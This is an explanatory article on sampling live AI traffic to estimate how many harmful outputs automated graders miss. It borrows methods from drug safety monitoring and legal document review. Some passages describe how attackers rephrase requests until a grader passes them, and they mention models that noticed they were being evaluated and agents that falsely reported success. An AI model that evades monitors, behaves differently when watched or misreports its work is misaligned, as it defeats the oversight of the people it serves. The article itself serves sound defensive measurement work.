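# Post-deployment surveillance for failures that automated graders miss

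## What a missed failure is, and what drug safety monitoring offers

Post-deployment surveillance for missed failures means searching an AI system's live traffic for harmful or rule-breaking behaviour that the developer's automated checks did not catch. Its methods come largely from medicine, where regulators and manufacturers have long had to find harms caused by drugs, vaccines and devices already in use.

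A widely used chatbot or coding agent produces far more output than any staff could read, so the developer passes its conversations and actions to a second program, a grader, which labels each one as a failure or not. A grader may be a small classifier trained on labelled examples, or a large language model (often called an "LLM judge" or "autorater") with a written policy in its prompt. A failure is an output or action that breaks the policy, such as working instructions for a weapon or an agent deleting files that its user told it to leave alone. Staff may review some or all of the flagged items. Usually nobody looks at the unflagged items, and any failure among them is a miss.

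### Counting misses

Suppose a developer handles 10,000,000 conversations a week, of which 1,000 are true failures. The grader flags 50,000 conversations, including 900 of the failures, and misses the other 100. The figures are invented for easy arithmetic.

| | Failure | Not a failure | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 900 (caught) | 49,100 (false alarms) | 50,000 |
| Unflagged | 100 (misses) | 9,949,900 | 9,950,000 |
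| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

In practice, the standard of truth for the columns is a reference label, usually the verdict of human reviewers who have a procedure for settling disagreements. Reviewers make mistakes too, but we assume for now that their verdicts are correct.

Write C for the failures caught, M for the misses and U for the number of unflagged items. Two rates then describe what the grader lets through:

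- miss rate = M / (C + M) = 100 / 1,000 = 10%
- residual rate = M / U = 100 / 9,950,000, or about 1 in 100,000

The miss rate is the share of all failures that go unflagged, which equals one minus the grader's sensitivity. The residual rate is the share of unflagged items that are failures. The two are easily confused, but they give very different impressions of the same results. In a single week, one failure in ten can go unflagged (a miss rate of 10%) while 99.999% of unflagged conversations are clean (a residual rate of 0.001%).

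The two rates can also change independently, because the miss rate measures how well the grader catches failures and the residual rate measures how much harm remains in the traffic that nobody checks. If attackers send ten times as many harmful requests and the grader still catches 90% of the resulting failures, the miss rate stays at 10% while the residual rate rises to about 1 in 10,000. If only 500 failures occur in a quiet week and the grader catches 400, the miss rate doubles to 20% and the residual rate hardly changes.

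Since M equals the residual rate times U, a developer who can estimate the residual rate can work out the miss rate. But a tiny error in the residual rate can cause a large error in the miss rate. If 900 failures are caught and the true residual rate is 2 in 100,000 instead of 1, the miss rate is about 18% instead of 10%.

### What checking only the flagged items leaves unknown

Suppose staff review all 50,000 flagged conversations and nothing else. They find 900 failures, so the grader's precision (the share of flagged conversations that are failures) is 1.8%. They can now fill in the top row of the table, but the bottom row is still blank except for its total.

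Medical statisticians call this situation partial verification. It arises when a clinic gives the definitive test, such as a biopsy, only to patients whose screening test was positive. The clinic learns how many of the positives were false, but not how many patients with cancer tested negative. An AI developer who reviews only flagged items has the same problem. Finding 900 failures among 50,000 flags is consistent with 100 missed failures that week (a 10% miss rate), 900 (50%) or 9,100 (91%). Reviewing the flagged items more carefully can't show which is correct. If the developer computes sensitivity from the reviewed items alone, the result will be 100%, because the grader flagged every failure in that set.

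Proposals for monitoring AI systems often follow this pattern. For hospitals that use language models, *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) recommends frequent, cheap screening by judge models and less frequent human review of the cases they flag. This uses scarce reviewers sensibly if the aim is to act on known problems, but by itself it is partial verification and yields no miss rate. Kellogg and colleagues also say that the judge models need validation and continuing oversight. To measure misses, that validation has to include labels on items the judge passed.

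### Why testing before release does not settle the matter

Drug regulators no longer rely only on tests done before release, which suggests that measuring the miss rate once, before release, is not enough either. According to *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024), trials before approval generally enrol no more than 3,000 people. They also tend to leave out the youngest and oldest, people with several illnesses and people who take other medicines, so the participants differ from later patients. Even if its participants were representative, a trial of 3,000 would have about a 74% chance of containing no case of a harm that affects one patient in 10,000.

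European drug labels class a side effect as "very rare" if it affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 people. The misses in the example are ten times rarer than that threshold, at 1 in 100,000 unflagged conversations, so a random sample of 3,000 such conversations would contain 0.03 misses on average. Developers therefore also test graders on known failures, which they write on purpose or collect from past incidents and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave), and count how many the grader flags. A set of 1,000 written failures gives a fairly precise miss rate for the kinds of failure its writers thought of, but not for other kinds, where the grader presumably does worst.

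There are good reasons to expect such kinds. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring deployed AI in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), points out that evaluations before release take place mostly in controlled settings, that the same input can produce different outputs, and that some models have detected when someone was evaluating them, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at Google, observes that real questions often differ dramatically from those in academic test sets, and that people adapt their prompts as they gain experience with a model. Both papers are about AI systems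 rather than their graders, but the argument also applies to graders, because a grader reads what the system and its users write, and a new use of the system gives it new material.

Doctors prescribe a drug "off-label" when they use it for a purpose its label doesn't cover. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) write that off-label uses and unexpected side effects are nearly impossible to anticipate before a drug's release. They add that developers often design generative AI to be open-ended. Such a system has no equivalent of a drug label listing its approved uses.

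### The parts of drug safety monitoring and their counterparts

Medicine responds to these limits with pharmacovigilance, which means detecting, assessing, understanding and preventing the adverse effects of drugs on the market. *From Theory to Practice* (2025) describes it as a cycle of collecting and analysing information, having experts assess it, deciding on action, communicating the decision and monitoring the consequences.

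Regulators collect spontaneous reports of suspected drug reactions from patients, doctors and manufacturers in databases such as the US FAERS and the European EudraVigilance. Researchers also conduct active surveillance, searching health records for diagnoses or laboratory results that follow a prescription more often than expected. Unlike spontaneous reporting, active surveillance does not depend on someone noticing a reaction and choosing to report it.

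Analysts then test the counts repeatedly as data accumulate. Vaccine programmes use sequential tests, which allow this without a growing risk of false alarm. *An algorithm to detect unexpected increases in frequency of reports* describes an automatic check for sudden rises in reports about a product. In a test on EudraVigilance, the check detected 8 of 13 known past problems. It found all the manufacturing defects in the set from reports of harm alone, without anyone having reported a defect, and did worse on medication errors. The sample is small because such problems are rare, but the 5 undetected cases show that surveillance also misses some of them.

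A rise in reports is only a signal, meaning evidence strong enough to start an investigation. Investigators check whether the drug caused the harm, sometimes by stopping it to see whether the symptom goes away (dechallenge) or giving it again to see whether the symptom returns (rechallenge). If it did, the regulator may change the label or the dose, or withdraw the product. In an example from Weidinger and colleagues, reports to VAERS, the US database for vaccine reactions, helped to reveal myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. A warning followed, along with adjusted dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

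Each part has a counterpart in the search for missed failures:

| Drug safety | Surveillance of a grader |
| --- | --- |
| Spontaneous reports from patients and doctors | Incident reports from users, employees, researchers, victims or authorities |
| Active surveillance of health records | Human review of a sample of unflagged traffic |
| Repeated testing of case counts | Sequential tests on counts of confirmed misses |
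| Investigation of cause | Adjudicated review, replay of the logged conversation through the grader, and a look-back for similar cases |
| Change of label or dose, withdrawal | Repair of the grader, a changed threshold, restriction or rollback of the model |

In 2021, Peter Embí, a professor of biomedical informatics, proposed the term "algorithmovigilance" for applying drug safety practices to algorithms. Embí (2024), in *Enabling Effectiveness, Safety, and Equity via Algorithmovigilance*, defines it as the methods for evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing the adverse effects of algorithms in health care. Balendran and colleagues give the most detailed account of how to apply these practices, taking five from drug safety and asking what each would require for medical AI.

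The first proposed practice is evaluation after approval, which includes tests on data from later periods and other hospitals to find a system's blind spots, and periodic updates of its safety record like the ones drug makers must file. The second is case reporting. Anyone in contact with the system should be able to report an "adverse AI-system reaction", with the software version, the other systems that fed into the decision and the sequence of events. The third is a shared vocabulary, so that two hospitals with the same problem file it under the same heading. The fourth is causality assessment. Attempts to reproduce the error replace rechallenge, in which a patient takes the drug again to see whether the reaction returns. Engineers also run ablation studies, removing one component at a time to find the cause. The last is dissemination through a document that lists a system's known adverse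 events by seriousness and frequency, as a drug's official product summary does.

Most of this fits a grader with small changes. A useful report of a miss would record the grader's version, threshold and prompt as well as the model's version. Rechallenge takes almost no effort, since an engineer can run the same logged text through the grader again, or through last month's grader. The scheme has no method for estimating how many cases went unreported, which is the central quantity for graders. Balendran and colleagues also present no trial of their five practices, so the case for them is an analogy that rests on the record of drug safety and on how similar the two fields are.

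### Where the parallel breaks down, and where AI has the advantage

The largest difference is that attackers adapt to monitoring, whereas a side effect does not change when a regulator starts looking for it. A person who wants forbidden output from a chatbot will try different phrasings until the grader misses one, then reuse that phrasing and perhaps share it. These misses come in bursts, so last month's miss rate is a poor guide to next week's. Adversaries also undermine the fifth practice. A drug company can print every known side effect on a leaflet without risk, but a public list of what a grader misses would show people how to evade it. And the person who obtained the forbidden output is unlikely to report it, which makes under-reporting, already a problem in drug safety, even harder to fix.

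AI products also change more often than drugs. A pill sold this year is chemically the same as one sold ten years ago, so evidence about it accumulates, but AI developers may replace a model or a grader within weeks. Balendran and colleagues note that AI systems are easier to update than drugs, which helps developers fix failures. Frequent updates also make misses harder to measure, because at 1 miss in 100,000 unflagged items, there may still be little evidence about one version when the next arrives. Kellogg and colleagues warn that companies building on a vendor's model may not always find out when the vendor updates its weights.

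Harm may also occur after the conversation log ends. If any record shows whether the user followed the dangerous medical advice or ran the malicious code, another organisation holds it. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues would like monitoring to extend eventually to health outcomes, but concede that data silos may prevent this. The definition of a failure therefore refers to the output and the policy. Reviewers can judge a miss from the log without knowing what happened afterwards, but they learn little about how much damage it did.

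AI developers are much better placed than drug regulators in one respect, because they often hold a complete log of the traffic and can score it again. No one can go back and examine past patients with a newly invented test. A developer who discovers a new kind of miss in October can run an improved grader over all the unflagged conversations from September, provided the logs still exist. The developer also knows exactly how many conversations took place and how many the grader flagged, so the denominators in the table are already known.

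The advantage of having logs to re-score is limited. Logs get deleted, sometimes because contracts or privacy law require it. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure among the open difficulties, and Balendran and colleagues note that automatic logs can lack the context needed to interpret or reproduce an error. Reading logs also intrudes on people more than drug studies do, since drug studies can usually use de-identified data. And a second grader run over old logs finds only the failures it can recognise, so people still need to read a sample of the logs, even where re-scoring is cheap.

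### How common such surveillance is

There seem to be no good figures on how many AI developers look for missed failures. The number that circulates comes from medical devices. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, write that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) include a post-deployment surveillance plan. They cite Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024), *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, which covers 692 devices approved between 1995 and 2023. That review's finding is narrower than a count of surveillance plans, since it reports that 9.0% of the approvals, about 62 devices, contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance.

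The paraphrase is imprecise in both directions. The 9% figure probably understates how many manufacturers do any monitoring, because a manufacturer may monitor a device without saying so in its public approval summary. But the share that would learn their miss rate could be below 9%, because a study of a device's general performance does not necessarily look for the cases the device missed. The figure is fair evidence that regulated makers of AI seldom document surveillance. However, it concerns medical devices, and Dolin and colleagues expressly exclude large language models from their argument, so it is not an estimate for graders of chatbot traffic.

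Failures after approval are hard to measure for a similar reason. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of AI devices cleared up to July 2023 had reported adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled, both lower than for other devices cleared by the same route. AI devices may be safer, but a low count of reported events is weak evidence of few failures when the reports are poor. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, a study of the FDA's database of device reports, found entries with much missing or misleading information and no record of the main risks particular to AI, such as unrepresentative training data.

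For generative AI, the evidence is mostly expert testimony. Rao and colleagues, who consulted about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, describe best practices and validated methods for monitoring deployed systems as still "nascent". They list how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring among the open questions. One developer, OpenAI, has published a partial check of its monitor against failures found by other means. IT Brief UK reported in March 2026 that the monitor, which covers OpenAI's internal coding agents, had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported. This result covers only the failures employees noticed.

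## Sampling unflagged traffic for human review

A developer can estimate how many failures its grader misses by having people read a random sample of the 9,950,000 conversations that the grader passed. Because misses are rare, a simple random sample has to be very large. Survey statisticians have ways to reduce the number of reviews, but these work well for some kinds of miss and badly for others.

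### The procedure

1. Define the sampling frame, the set of logged items from which the sample will come. The developer chooses a period and a unit (a message, a conversation or a whole agent run) and counts the items. In the running example, the frame is the week's 9,950,000 unflagged conversations.
2. Give every item in the frame a known chance of selection and draw at random. The chances may differ between items, but the developer has to record them.
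3. Have reviewers judge each drawn item against the written policy, without seeing the grader's score, and settle their disagreements. It helps to mix in some flagged items, so that reviewers don't assume everything in front of them is clean.
4. Weight each confirmed miss by the number of items it stands for. A miss that had a 1 in 100 chance of selection counts as 100 misses.
5. Report an interval along with the estimate.

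The developer should also set the sample size in advance. If reviewers stop as soon as the result looks good, the usual confidence intervals are no longer valid, and the developer needs a sequential test instead.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose that a fraction p of the unflagged conversations are failures and that reviewers read n of them, drawn uniformly. Each draw avoids a failure with probability 1 − p, so the chance that the whole sample contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. If reviewers find nothing, the developer can rule out any p that would have made this result very unlikely. With 5% as the cut-off:

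- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3/n, since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small

According to the rule of three, after n reviews that find no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the residual failure rate is below 3/n. Drug safety specialists use the same rule when a trial records no cases of a particular side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance prefers this rule to rates of spontaneous reports for judging how common a side effect is.

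The rule also gives the size of sample needed to find something. At 1 miss in 99,500 unflagged conversations, reviewers must read about 3 × 99,500 = 298,500 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At two minutes each, that is a week's work for about 250 people. Smaller samples can come back clean while the grader is missing most failures:

| Reviews with no miss found | Upper limit on residual rate | Upper limit on misses that week | Upper limit on miss rate |
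| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9,950 | 92% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 995 | 53% |
| 298,500 | 1 in 99,500 | 100 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 333,000 | 30 | 3% |

A developer can also start by setting a target for the share of failures the grader must catch. *SemReuse* (2026), which concerns the reuse of stored answers to natural-language database queries, gives a formula for the number of misses a target allows. If a search has found G true cases and must find at least a share t of all of them, it can miss at most G(1 − t)/t. A grader that has caught 900 failures can therefore miss at most 100 if the target is 90%, or 47 if it is 95%. To show that the grader meets the 95% target, the developer would need about 630,000 reviews without a failure.

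The rule of three is an approximation. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact upper bound for a clean sample, 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error (0.05 for 95% confidence). With 7 clean observations, the exact bound is 35% and the rule of three gives 43%, but with 3,000 the two are practically equal. The exact form is useful for very small samples and for confidence levels other than 95%. A developer that never draws the same conversation twice needs slightly fewer reviews, about 293,700 in the example.

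If reviewers do find misses, the exact upper limit is the value of p at which a sample of n would contain that many or fewer only 5% of the time. For rare failures, this amounts to replacing the 3 in 3/n with 4.74 after one miss, 6.30 after two and 16.96 after ten.

Finding one miss proves that the grader has a gap but gives little information about its size. Even about 995,000 reviews would find only 10 misses on average. The 95% interval for a count of 10 is 4.8 to 18.4, which would put the week's misses between 48 and 184 and the miss rate between 5% and 17%, a roughly threefold range.

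These figures assume that reviewers recognise every failure they read. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, allowed for imperfect reviewers when they planned human checks of AI test transcripts. To rule out a violation rate of 5%, they needed 60 clean transcripts if graders recognised every violation, and about 75 if graders recognised 80%. Assuming the same 80% recognition rate here would raise the number of reviews from 298,500 to about 373,000.

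### Stratifying by the grader's score

Most graders give each conversation a score, such as an estimated probability that it breaks the policy, and flag those above a threshold. Conversations just below the threshold are more likely to be failures than those near zero. The developer can therefore divide the unflagged conversations into strata by score and review a larger share of the conversations in the higher-scoring strata.

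Suppose the top-scoring 1% of unflagged conversations, 99,500 of them, contain 80 of the 100 misses. About 1 in 1,244 of these conversations is a miss, so reviewing 3,730 of them gives a 95% chance of finding one. The other 20 misses, which the grader scored as safe, are among the remaining 9,850,500 conversations. Reviewers would have to read about 1.48 million of those for the same chance.

Stratifying by grader score reduces the number of reviews needed to find borderline misses, but it doesn't help find failures that the grader did not detect at all. These failures may matter more. If an attacker finds a phrasing that the grader classifies as harmless, the resulting failures will have low scores.

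Because reviewers read a larger share of the top stratum, its misses are over-represented in what they find. The developer corrects for this with the inverse-probability estimator, also known as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

- estimated misses = the sum of 1/πᵢ over all confirmed misses

Here πᵢ is conversation i's chance of entering the sample. Poor grader scores make the estimate less precise, but it is still right on average because the weights depend only on how the developer drew the sample.

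A weekly estimate of misses can be right on average and still be wrong nearly every week. If reviewers read 10,000 conversations from each stratum, each miss they find in the top stratum counts as 9.95 misses, and each one they find among the remaining, low-scoring conversations counts as 985. In most weeks they will find about 8 misses in the top stratum and none elsewhere, for an estimate of 80. In about one week in fifty, they will also find one miss among the low-scoring conversations, which raises the estimate to about 1,065. Over many weeks, the estimates average out to the true count of 100.

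The width of the interval reflects this problem. After a typical week, with 8 misses found in the upper stratum and none in the lower, the estimated miss rate is 8%, but its upper limit is 81% (with the 5% chance of error split equally between the strata). Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the lower stratum, where finding no misses in 10,000 reviews does not rule out about 3,600 misses in the stratum as a whole.

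An estimate of missed cases can depend heavily on the weight given to one reviewed record. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used an automated model to find pregnancies in police reports of car crashes. Reviewers checked 28 reports that the model had marked negative and found one miss, which counted as 4.9 misses after weighting. The 27 correct negatives had an average weight of about 55. If the miss had been given that weight, the estimated number of misses would have been about eleven times as high.

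### Dividing the reviews between strata

The best division of a fixed number of reviews depends on the purpose. For the most precise estimate of total misses, the number of reviews in each stratum should be proportional to

- N × √(p(1 − p))

where N is the number of items in the stratum and p is the share of them that are failures. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. In the example, it assigns 17% of the reviews to the top 1% of conversations and 83% to the rest. To estimate the 100 misses with a standard error of 30, the developer would need about 316,000 reviews, compared with 1.1 million for a uniform sample.

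That saving, a factor of 3.5, helps but doesn't make the problem easy. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a similar gain for a language model that sorted notes of interviews with firms by topic. Stratified sampling, with 60 notes drawn from each tenth of the model's score range, gave an estimate of recall (or sensitivity) with almost three times less variance than random sampling did.

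To apply the formula, the developer has to guess each stratum's failure rate from a pilot or from earlier weeks. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, discusses studies in which a language model rates every item and people rate only some, and similarly recommends using more of the human ratings on the types of item where the model's ratings predict human ones poorly. A developer who mainly wants examples for repairing the grader would do the opposite of Neyman allocation and put nearly every review into the top stratum, which would make the estimate of the miss rate very imprecise.

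Under any allocation, every conversation in the frame must keep some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for items that had none. This includes low-scoring conversations, even though reviewers hardly ever find misses among them. If the developer in the example skipped them, it would estimate 80 misses and a miss rate of 8%, close to the true 10%. But if a new attack raised the low-scoring misses from 20 to 2,000, the true miss rate would rise to 70% and the estimate would still be 8%.

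A very small chance creates a different problem, because the occasional miss then carries a huge weight. Analysts measure the general effect of unequal weights with Kish's effective sample size:

- effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With equal weights, this is the number of reviews. In the design with 10,000 reviews in each stratum, it is about 10,200, or roughly half of the 20,000 reviews. However, the formula does not account for what reviewers find. This design yields about 8 misses a week, where a uniform sample of 20,000 would yield 0.2, so the developer should also track the number of confirmed misses.

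### From the residual rate to the miss rate

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for partial verification in 1983, for use with medical tests. Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, explains it with worked cases. For a grader, it turns the residual rate into a miss rate:

- miss rate = U × r / (F × q + U × r)

The developer can estimate the miss rate by sampling both flagged and unflagged items. If staff check 5,000 of the 50,000 flagged items (F) and find 90 failures, the share of checked flags that are failures (q) is 1.8%, and the estimated number of failures caught (F × q) is 900. If a sample of the 9.95 million unflagged items (U) gives an estimated residual failure rate (r) of 1 in 99,500, the estimated number of failures missed (U × r) is 100. The estimated miss rate is then 100 out of 1,000 failures, or 10%.

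In one of Alonzo's hypothetical examples, doctors verify everyone with a positive test but only 10% of those with a negative one. The test's true sensitivity is 80%, but it appears to be 98% among the verified patients. The correction brings it back to 80%. The difference was larger in a real study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain who had a heart scan for coronary artery disease. Only 78 went on to have the definitive test. The scan's sensitivity was 74.1% among those 78 and 24.0% after correction.

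The correction assumes that, among people with the same test result, the decision to verify does not depend on whether they are ill. That is doubtful for the chest-pain study, because doctors may well have sent patients with a negative scan for the definitive test when something else worried them. If so, the 24.0% is too low. An AI developer can guarantee that the assumption holds by sampling unflagged conversations at random, but not by relying on whichever ones staff happened to open.

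When reviewers find only a few misses, the resulting estimate is unstable, even if the sample was perfectly random. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) describes a hypothetical screening study of 500 people in which finding one missed cancer instead of two raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%, and finding none raises it to 100%. The paper also cites a published study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer, which found no misses and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but one miss would have reduced it to 70%. By contrast, in a heart study with 32 confirmed misses, the sensitivity would only change to 68% with 25 misses or 62% with 40. A developer who finds no misses should therefore report the upper limit from the rule of three instead of an estimate of zero.

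Mohl and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with AI graders. They built "scanners", language models that read transcripts of AI agents taking benchmark tests and flag flaws in the tests. People then reviewed a sample of flagged and unflagged transcripts, aiming for 25 of each per benchmark, and the team weighted the results by inverse probability. They aimed to verify 100 flaws but found that hard to reach. The GPT-5.4 scanner that looked for broken tools caught an estimated 74% of them, with an interval from 42% to 100%. Flaws of this kind were also far more common than the failures in the running example. Mohl and colleagues calculated that at a prevalence of 10%, people would have to screen about 1,000 transcripts to find 100 flaws. With 1 failure in 10,000 conversations, they would need a random sample of about a million to find 100 failures.

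### Pinterest's daily measurement

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes in unusual detail a weighted sampling system that Pinterest has run every day for over a year. The system measures prevalence, defined as the share of a day's views that went to content breaking a given policy. Prevalence is closer to a residual rate than a miss rate because it excludes content that moderation stopped.

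Each item of content receives a sampling weight:

- w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

C is the number of views that day, s is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models, and ν, γ and ε are settings. An item's chance on each draw is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. In production ν and γ both equal 1, so the chance is roughly proportional to views times risk. The small constant ε keeps the chance above zero when the score is very low, and new content without a score gets a stand-in such as the day's median. A chatbot conversation usually has one reader, so a chatbot developer using this formula could drop C and use s^γ + ε.

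The population may contain tens of millions of items a day. To avoid holding them all in memory, the software reads them as a stream and gives each one the key −ln(u)/w, where u is a random number between 0 and 1 and w is the item's weight. It keeps the items with the smallest keys. Items with higher weights tend to get smaller keys, so they are more likely to be kept.

A language model that can read images and text then labels each sampled item. Y is 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 if not. With p as the chance of selection on each draw, the estimate is:

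- prevalence = sum of (C × Y / p) / sum of (C / p)

This is the Hansen–Hurwitz ratio estimator, which uses inverse weighting as before. People check only a random subsample of the labels, and Pinterest normally reports the prevalence without correcting for the model's errors.

For a new policy, staff try γ = 0 (views only) and γ = 1 for a few days. They then raise γ only enough to get sufficient violations in the sample, while keeping the effective sample size above a set minimum. Raising γ too far can widen the interval. In a simulation, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed it by about another 15%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sample consisted of violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a handful of items with extreme weights dominated every estimate.

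Dobi and colleagues also simulated an outdated risk model by making the scores much less accurate. The estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, but the interval grew 63% wider. The effective sample size barely changed, so Pinterest also monitors the number of violations found. In production, weighting by risk raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas.

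For alerts, the system compares seven-day averages of prevalence. The smallest relative change it can reliably detect between two separate weeks is about 0.76 × h/θ, where h is half the width of the daily 95% interval and θ is the usual prevalence. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, this is 5.0% to 6.5%. If prevalence changes by more than that, the system pages a staff member. The team then relabels the same items and sends the most influential violations to policy experts before accepting that the change is real.

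This threshold is 2.8 standard errors, so under the formula's assumptions, chance alone would produce a larger difference in only about 1 comparison in 200. But a real change of exactly that size would trigger the alert only half the time. Dobi and colleagues call the formula a best case, because errors on successive days are often correlated.

Pinterest withholds the absolute prevalence of violations for sensitive policies and the accuracy of its models for each policy. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether users see a violation once in a thousand views or once in a million. They also cannot tell how much labelling errors distort the prevalence estimates, because the distortion depends on how rare violations are. The published evidence supports the sampling method but is of little use for judging how safe the platform is. It also does not directly show that the method would work at 1 failure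 in 100,000, since violations made up 0.5% of the simulated content.

### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers have sampled discarded documents for years. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests, and a large company may hold millions of documents. Software ranks them, people read those near the top, and the rest are discarded unread. In an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate how many relevant ones the search missed.

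Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, the manual for a widely used review program, defines the elusion rate as the percentage of documents in the "discard pile" that are relevant. This is another name for the residual rate. The law firm Sidley describes a patent dispute over portable neck fans in which an agreed order required the plaintiff to run an elusion test. These tests are appealing partly because, when relevant documents are rare, a random sample of the whole collection has to be very large to give a useful estimate of recall, as explained in *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence.

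However, a search can have a low elusion rate and still miss a large share of the relevant documents. In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, Douglas Forrest describes a company with 5,000,000 documents. Its reviewers mark 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and leave 4,000,000 unread. An elusion test finds 40 relevant documents in a sample of 2,000 unread ones, or 2%. That implies 80,000 relevant documents among the unread ones and a recall of 76% (250,000 out of 330,000).

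But the reviewers also made mistakes. Second samples from the two piles they had read show that only 225,000 of the "relevant" documents were relevant, and so were 300,000 of the "irrelevant" ones. Recall is then 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%. Forrest also quotes a June 2026 working paper from the law firm Redgrave about a review whose recall was 100% by an elusion test but 64% by an expert's blind review of a sample from the full collection. The elusion test could not detect relevant documents that the human reviewers had read and wrongly marked irrelevant.

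Forrest reports that in 2025 a judge in the *Insulin Pricing* litigation rejected a defendant's plan to rely on an elusion sample alone and required sampling from the full collection. He has advised plaintiffs' lawyers in that litigation and others, so he has an interest in stricter tests, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic. Relativity itself recommends an option that samples from all documents, although this option treats earlier human decisions as correct and doesn't send those documents back to reviewers.

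Staff can wrongly clear flagged conversations, just as documents can be wrongly marked irrelevant. If 1% of the 49,100 cleared conversations in the example were failures, the grader's own miss rate would fall to 7%, because it had flagged another 491 failures. But the process as a whole would have missed 591 of the 1,491 failures, or 40%. A developer who wants to know how much harm gets through should therefore draw a second sample from the cleared conversations.

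### Whether to score everything instead

Language models are much cheaper than human reviewers, so a developer might prefer to run a second model over all the unflagged traffic instead of sampling it. There is a good case for this, because a sample of 20,000 leaves more than 99% of conversations unread, and a developer can't act on failures nobody has found. The second model also doesn't need to be large.

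*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested a simple word-frequency classifier on records of AI agents to find cases where an agent had wrongly claimed success. The 10% of records that the classifier ranked as most suspicious contained 72% of these false successes. The best language-model judge found 13% when it flagged the same number of records. Each method also found some that the other missed, which supports running both.

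However, full scoring cannot show how many failures the classifier misses. The researchers knew that it had missed 28% of false successes because a benchmark records which tasks the agent completed, but live traffic has no such record. If a developer runs the same classifier over 9,950,000 conversations, it will flag some as suspicious and leave a slightly smaller unflagged set that contains an unknown number of failures.

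The second model may also miss the same failures as the first. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026) studied models that look for underwater waves in satellite radar images. Of the confirmed examples, 106 were missed by all five trained versions of the chosen model, and 34 were missed by every model of every type that the researchers tried. Even the 34 understates the problem, because the confirmed examples came from an already verified pool, which could not include examples that no one had noticed.

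Having a model score more items does little for precision if people check only a few of them. The job site Indeed's *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation* describes a case in which a language model classified about 4,000 records and people checked about 100 of them. The model labeled 56.4% of the records positive. Correcting for its errors with the Rogan–Gladen estimator raised the estimate to 66.6%, with an interval from 47.9% to 85.3%. Nearly all of that width comes from having only about 100 human checks, so the interval would have been almost as wide if the model had classified a million records.

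The two methods work best together. A developer can score every conversation with a cheap model, send the most suspicious ones to staff, and use the scores to define the strata for a random sample. The better the scores, the fewer reviews the sample needs, but some of those reviews must still go to conversations that every model rated safe.

### Traffic outside the frame

A sample can only represent the traffic it was drawn from, and some traffic is unavailable for sampling. Users delete conversations or choose private modes, and logs expire. Business customers' contracts may forbid the developer's staff from reading their data, or may include "zero-retention" terms that require the developer to discard the text as soon as the model has answered.

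These gaps are unlikely to be random, because a person who has obtained forbidden output has a reason to delete the conversation. Suppose that 2,000,000 of the 9,950,000 unflagged conversations are unreadable and that failures are ten times as common in those as in the rest. The week would then have about 281 misses instead of 100. If the grader still caught 900 failures, its miss rate would be 24%, but a developer who extrapolated from the readable sample to all traffic would report 10%.

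Forrest makes a similar point about legal searches that run in stages. If keywords find 50% of the relevant documents and the ranking software then finds 70% of those, the whole search finds only 35%. Likewise, if a grader screens traffic that contains 70% of all failures and flags 90% of those failures, it flags 63% of all failures.

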